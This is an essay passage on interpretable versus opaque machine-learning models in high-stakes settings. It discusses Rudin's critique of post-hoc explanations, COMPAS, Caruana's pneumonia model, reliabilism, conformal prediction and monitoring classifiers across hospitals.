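Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". The explanations Rudin has in mind are simpler models built to reproduce an opaque model's outputs. If such a model reproduced every output, people could use it instead of the opaque one. A model that reproduces 90% of them is wrong about one case in ten, and users cannot tell which.

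This follows from defining an explanation as a substitute for the whole model. An explanation of an opaque model has to be incomplete, but it can be entirely true if it makes a narrower claim. For example, "Pasting a tag into this X-ray changes the output to 'diseased'" is a correct statement about the tag reader, though it leaves out almost everything else about the model.

Rudin's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reason for them. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped predict them even among people of the same age and criminal history, and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race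 at all. It seems to be non-linear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear model could attribute to race an effect that comes from age and criminal history.

Heat maps have a different fault. They show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, the map of the evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky is almost the same as the map of the evidence that it shows a flute.

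*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can improve people's working understanding of a model, and can help doctors who use it make more accurate decisions and justify them. The gain in accuracy is probably small, judging by the experiments Haag combined.

### Why a simple model may be accurate enough

Readable models would be a poor alternative if they were much less accurate. Rudin compares COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about a person, with three rules that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for

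- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

and no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data, the two have similar rates of both kinds of error. The rules are also easier to apply correctly. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

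COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, which weakens this comparison. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. Studies that Rudin cites provide better evidence. In them, readable and opaque machine-learning models predicted new offences about equally well. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked for an opaque model and an explanation of it, but readable models did just as well, and one that Rudin had worked on won a prize.

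Rudin's general argument starts from the fact that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains all the models f whose error is close to that of the best one:

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy one is willing to accept. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model.

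In an interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin says that such sets are large when the data are noisy, and that her group has proved that simple models then do as well as complex ones under very general conditions. A small calculation shows part of the reason. Suppose a complicated rule always picks the likelier outcome, a simple rule agrees with it for 95% of people, and chance reverses the likelier outcome for a share e of people. The complicated rule's lead in accuracy is then

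0.05 × (1 − 2e)

This is five percentage points if chance plays no part, three if e is 20%, and one if e is 40%. Whether someone will repay a loan or commit another crime depends heavily on chance, so a complicated model can be only slightly more accurate than a simple one. Deep networks are far more accurate than simple models at tasks such as recognising a cat in a photograph, where chance hardly matters.

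For images, Rudin therefore proposes a different kind of readability. Her group's networks compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The weighted sum of the similarities determines the output, so the explanation is not post-hoc. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. But they are only partly readable, because they also learn what counts as similar. A person who sees that a network matched two heads may not know whether it matched their colour, their shape or the blur behind them.

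Nor does simplicity protect against shortcuts. CORELS looks for the rules that minimise

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Suppose the first hospital's staff recorded both the tags and the state of the lungs in a table. With λ = 0.01, "diseased if there is a tag" scores 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, while a rule that uses the lungs and is wrong 8% of the time scores 0.09. CORELS would choose the tag rule because its score is lower. But the staff would see the word "tag" in the rule before using it, and could look for another rule in the Rashomon set, which includes the lung rule if they accept a loss of three percentage points.

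### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, but that a less accurate system that learned readable rules found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

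The pattern was real, because patients with asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the people who most needed hospital care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so seemed to be at low risk. They used logistic regression instead, a simple model in which a person could change the weight for asthma by hand.

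Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a more flexible kind of readable model. It computes a risk score s by adding up separate terms:

s = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here b is a baseline, each fⱼ depends on a single feature such as age, and each fᵢⱼ depends on a pair of features. The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Each term involves at most two features, so a doctor can view it as a graph or a small heat map. The model had 46 single features and ten pairs.

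The table gives each model's accuracy score on 4,352 patients kept back for testing. The score is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 |
| Readable model, single features only | 0.854 |
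| Readable model with pairs | 0.858 |

The 1990s networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these data. The readable model closed most of that gap and also did better than two modern opaque methods.

The readable model had also learned the asthma pattern, but its graph made this obvious. A hypothetical patient whose score is −2.2 without the asthma term has a predicted 10% risk of death. If asthma contributes −0.5, the predicted risk falls to 6%. If a doctor changes the term to +0.5, it becomes 15%, and nothing else in the model changes. This correction would probably lower the model's performance on the test patients, because those with asthma had received intensive care, like those in the training data.

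The graphs also revealed similar patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease both seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because such patients got earlier or more aggressive treatment. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes a similar discovery about heart disease, and suggests that the old neural network had learned some of these patterns without anyone knowing. This is better evidence that people can find unsuspected faults than most heat-map experiments provide. The doctors did not have to suspect chest pain beforehand, because they saw every term, including those that would not have affected the patients they might have chosen to examine.

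### What a readable rule leaves open

Even a readable rule can be wrong at another hospital. Most patients in the model's data have a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, because nobody ordered the test or staff assumed the result was normal. The model treats a missing test as a sign of low risk, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order it for patients who look healthy. At a hospital that tests everybody, or that skips the test to save money, a missing test would not reliably distinguish those patients from others.

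A doctor there can at least read the rule and compare it with local practice, which she could not do with a neural network, but she has to know that the practice matters. The numbers don't show why a missing test goes with low risk, and Caruana and colleagues stress that their model is not causal. People who can see a formula may also overlook its mistakes, as they did with the unusual New York flats.

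Readable models can also be too large to study in full. Caruana and colleagues built the same kind of model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study carefully, so they showed, for each of three patients, the six terms that added most to that patient's risk. These explanations were faithful because they came directly from the model's own sum, but a doctor who reads six terms out of more than 4,000 is again judging a model from a few local explanations.

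### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Some philosophers and doctors object that medicine has never required people to understand a treatment before using it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise moods for decades without a settled account of why it works. In both cases, they had good evidence that patients got better.

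Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscles beneath it, because their theory of how the disease spreads implied that removing more tissue would stop it from returning. Clinical trials later found that less drastic operations worked as well. On this view, a hospital makes a similar mistake when it prefers a less accurate model because doctors can read it, and some patients will go undiagnosed.

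Hullman recounts a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao in *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (2026), in which an AI system has produced a cancer treatment that passed a large clinical trial, but no human understands how the system found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking the treatment, and critics answered that a patient with advanced cancer would welcome it.

A successful trial of a classifier in one hospital is weaker evidence about how it will perform in another than a successful drug trial would be. A drug trial probably does justify trusting the treatment in a new patient, since it tested the treatment itself on people with the same disease. A pill contains the same molecule in every hospital, and human bodies respond to it in broadly similar ways. A classifier's input also depends on the scanner, the staff's habits and how they keep records, and a hospital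 can change all of these in a week.

In a 2025 review of the debate about medical AI, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. Doctors who make the final decision may catch some of the errors, but they are less likely to do so if the advice draws them towards the wrong diagnosis, as it did in the trial with biased models.

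### Reliability as a justification

The philosophical theory of reliabilism supports basing trust on testing. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the person knows how the process works. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compared such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup today is more likely to be followed by another tomorrow if it came from a reliable machine than if an unreliable one made it by luck.

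Computational reliabilism builds on this theory and accepts validation, a record of success and expert scrutiny as grounds for trust. Durán and Formanek, who set it out in 2018 for computer simulations, also accept tests of whether results hold when a simulation's assumptions change. They consider expert judgement a rather weak ground for trust by itself.

Durán and Formanek's version is stricter than Goldman's in one respect, because researchers who rely on a method of checking must also have reasons to consider it reliable. The two admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

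Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the account to medical AI. They point out that explanations lead to a similar chain. A doctor who doubts a classifier and consults a heat map needs a reason to trust the program that drew the map. Some programs don't warrant that trust, including the ones whose maps hardly changed when researchers randomised the network. But the same experiment shows that people can check an explanation method, so needing a further reason doesn't put explanations at a disadvantage. Durán and Jongsma themselves count transparency as one more source of evidence that a model is reliable.

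Reliabilism also limits how far a track record extends. Durán and Formanek write that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that reliability varies between institutions. In their example, Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. As with Goodman's emeralds, the theory has no rule for deciding which similarities count.

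Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, warns against treating a high test score as proof of reliability. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on the scale used for the pneumonia models. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, because reliability also depends on sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other experts. That seems correct, but experts who reject the network without running it are judging how it classifies people as well as its test results. They reject it partly because they know it relies on the distance between people's eyes and the curve of their mouths.

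A doctor may be justified in believing a model's prediction and still be unsure what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe a model that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Two doctors could both accept the prediction, but one might give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that reliability is not enough when using a model needs a moral justification, and that people have to build careful human procedures around its outputs.

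### Tests at new hospitals

Testing on new data can reveal failures that a held-out score misses. The second hospital can run the classifier silently, recording its outputs without acting on them and later comparing them with the diagnoses. If half of the hospital's patients are sick, the tag reader will misclassify half of all patients. Among 20 patients, it would have a 99% chance of making at least five mistakes, compared with 0.3% for a classifier that was right 95% of the time. The staff would discover within 20 patients that the classifier doesn't work there, even if nobody suspected the tags.

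Tests at several hospitals are weaker evidence of how a classifier will do at a new hospital than the number of patients suggests. Patients at one hospital share its scanners and practices, so the relevant sample size is the number of hospitals. If a classifier does well at ten hospitals chosen at random, the formula for a run of good cases gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the share of hospitals where it would fail. Testing thousands more patients at each of the ten doesn't lower this bound. The classifier would have to succeed at 59 randomly chosen hospitals to bring the bound below 5%, and developers rarely choose hospitals at random.

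### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A hospital can also use a program that compares each new X-ray with the training images, often by comparing the network's activations, and warns staff if the difference is too large. The program might catch a picture of a foot or a badly overexposed image, but it would not catch an X-ray without a tag, because half of the training images had no tag.

The shift is visible only in a group of images. At the first hospital, the chance that 20 random patients all lack a tag is about one in a million. A program that compares groups could therefore detect the shift on the first day if it measures something that depends on tags, such as the classifier's outputs. The classifier labels half the patients at the first hospital "diseased" and none at the second. Comparing these outputs requires no diagnoses, but it can't distinguish a failed classifier from a healthier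 group of patients.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any model, however opaque:

1. The hospital takes n patients with known diagnoses who played no part in training. It gives each a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means a bad prediction.
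2. It chooses an acceptable error rate α and sorts the scores from low to high. The threshold q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new patient, it works out the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were correct, and keeps every diagnosis with a score of at most q.

The result is that

P(the set contains the right diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes that the old patients and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that it is no higher than q is at least 1 − α.

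Suppose the tag reader gives "diseased" a probability of 95% if there is a tag and 5% if there is none. Of 999 patients at the first hospital, about 950 will have a score of 0.05 and the rest 0.95. With α = 10%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score, which is 0.05. Each set therefore contains a single diagnosis, and about 95% of the sets are right, above the guaranteed 90%.

At the second hospital, every set contains only "healthy". If half the patients are sick, half the sets are wrong, and you can't tell this from the sets themselves. The guarantee doesn't apply because the patients are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Even at the first hospital, the guarantee holds only on average, and the set is always wrong for sick patients without a tag.

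The second hospital can restore the guarantee by choosing the threshold from its own diagnosed patients. About half of them have a score of 0.95, so q becomes 0.95 and every set contains both diagnoses. These sets don't help a doctor, but they show that the classifier is useless at this hospital.

If a hospital has no diagnoses of its own, it can use a version of the method that gives more weight to old patients who resemble the new ones, but someone has to decide which similarities matter. If the staff match patients by tags alone, they will use the first hospital's patients without tags, 95% of whom were healthy, and the results will again imply that nearly all the "healthy" sets are right. To avoid this, they would have to match patients by the state of their lungs as well.

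### Monitoring a model in use

Monitoring continues the test after the hospital starts to act on the classifier's outputs. It can reveal changes that nobody foresaw, but usually only after some patients have been harmed. Small faults take a long time to detect. If a new scanner raises the error rate from 5% to 7%, the hospital needs diagnoses for about 800 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a standard statistical test. By then the classifier will have misclassified about 16 more patients than it would have at the old rate.

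The hospital's actions also make the results harder to interpret. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to die and she survives, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the record, whether doctors saved her because of the warning or she would have survived anyway.

### What explanations add to a track record

Testing works well for the tag reader, since 20 patients are enough to expose it. The pneumonia model's fault is much harder to find this way. Its developers could have tested it on past records from 59 other hospitals, and it would have passed wherever patients with asthma went straight to intensive care. The guarantee from conformal prediction would have held on those records, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have flagged the patients with asthma, because such patients were common in the training data.

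The prediction would have become false only when hospitals used it to send patients with asthma home, without the treatment that kept their risk low. Monitoring would have detected this through deaths, and a clinical trial would have exposed some patients to the same danger. Doctors could foresee the problem from the readable rule because they knew that asthma is dangerous and how their hospitals treated it.

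The researchers could have discovered how the network treated asthma without a readable model, by changing that one entry in a patient's record and watching the predicted risk fall. They could have tested each of the 46 features this way, but not every combination, since even 46 yes-or-no features have about 70 trillion combinations. A readable model with few interactions saves people most of this search, and a good explanation of an opaque model can help them choose where to begin.

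A track record shows that a model has worked, and an explanation can give a reason to expect that it will keep working or stop. Someone who knows that an espresso machine needs soft water can predict trouble in a town with hard water. For many AI systems, nobody has such a reason yet. Beisbart wrote in October 2026 that even computer scientists struggle to understand why some models perform exceptionally well on new data, and that the epistemology of AI is not yet an established field. If people don't know why a model has been reliable, they can't say which changes would make it unreliable.

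Reading a model often produces only a guess that somebody then has to test. In the pneumonia model, the risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement, which could affect people's insurance and how soon they see a doctor. They wonder whether the second jump occurs because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but it may also be an accident of the data. To find out, they propose retraining the model on another sample of patients and checking whether the jump is still there.
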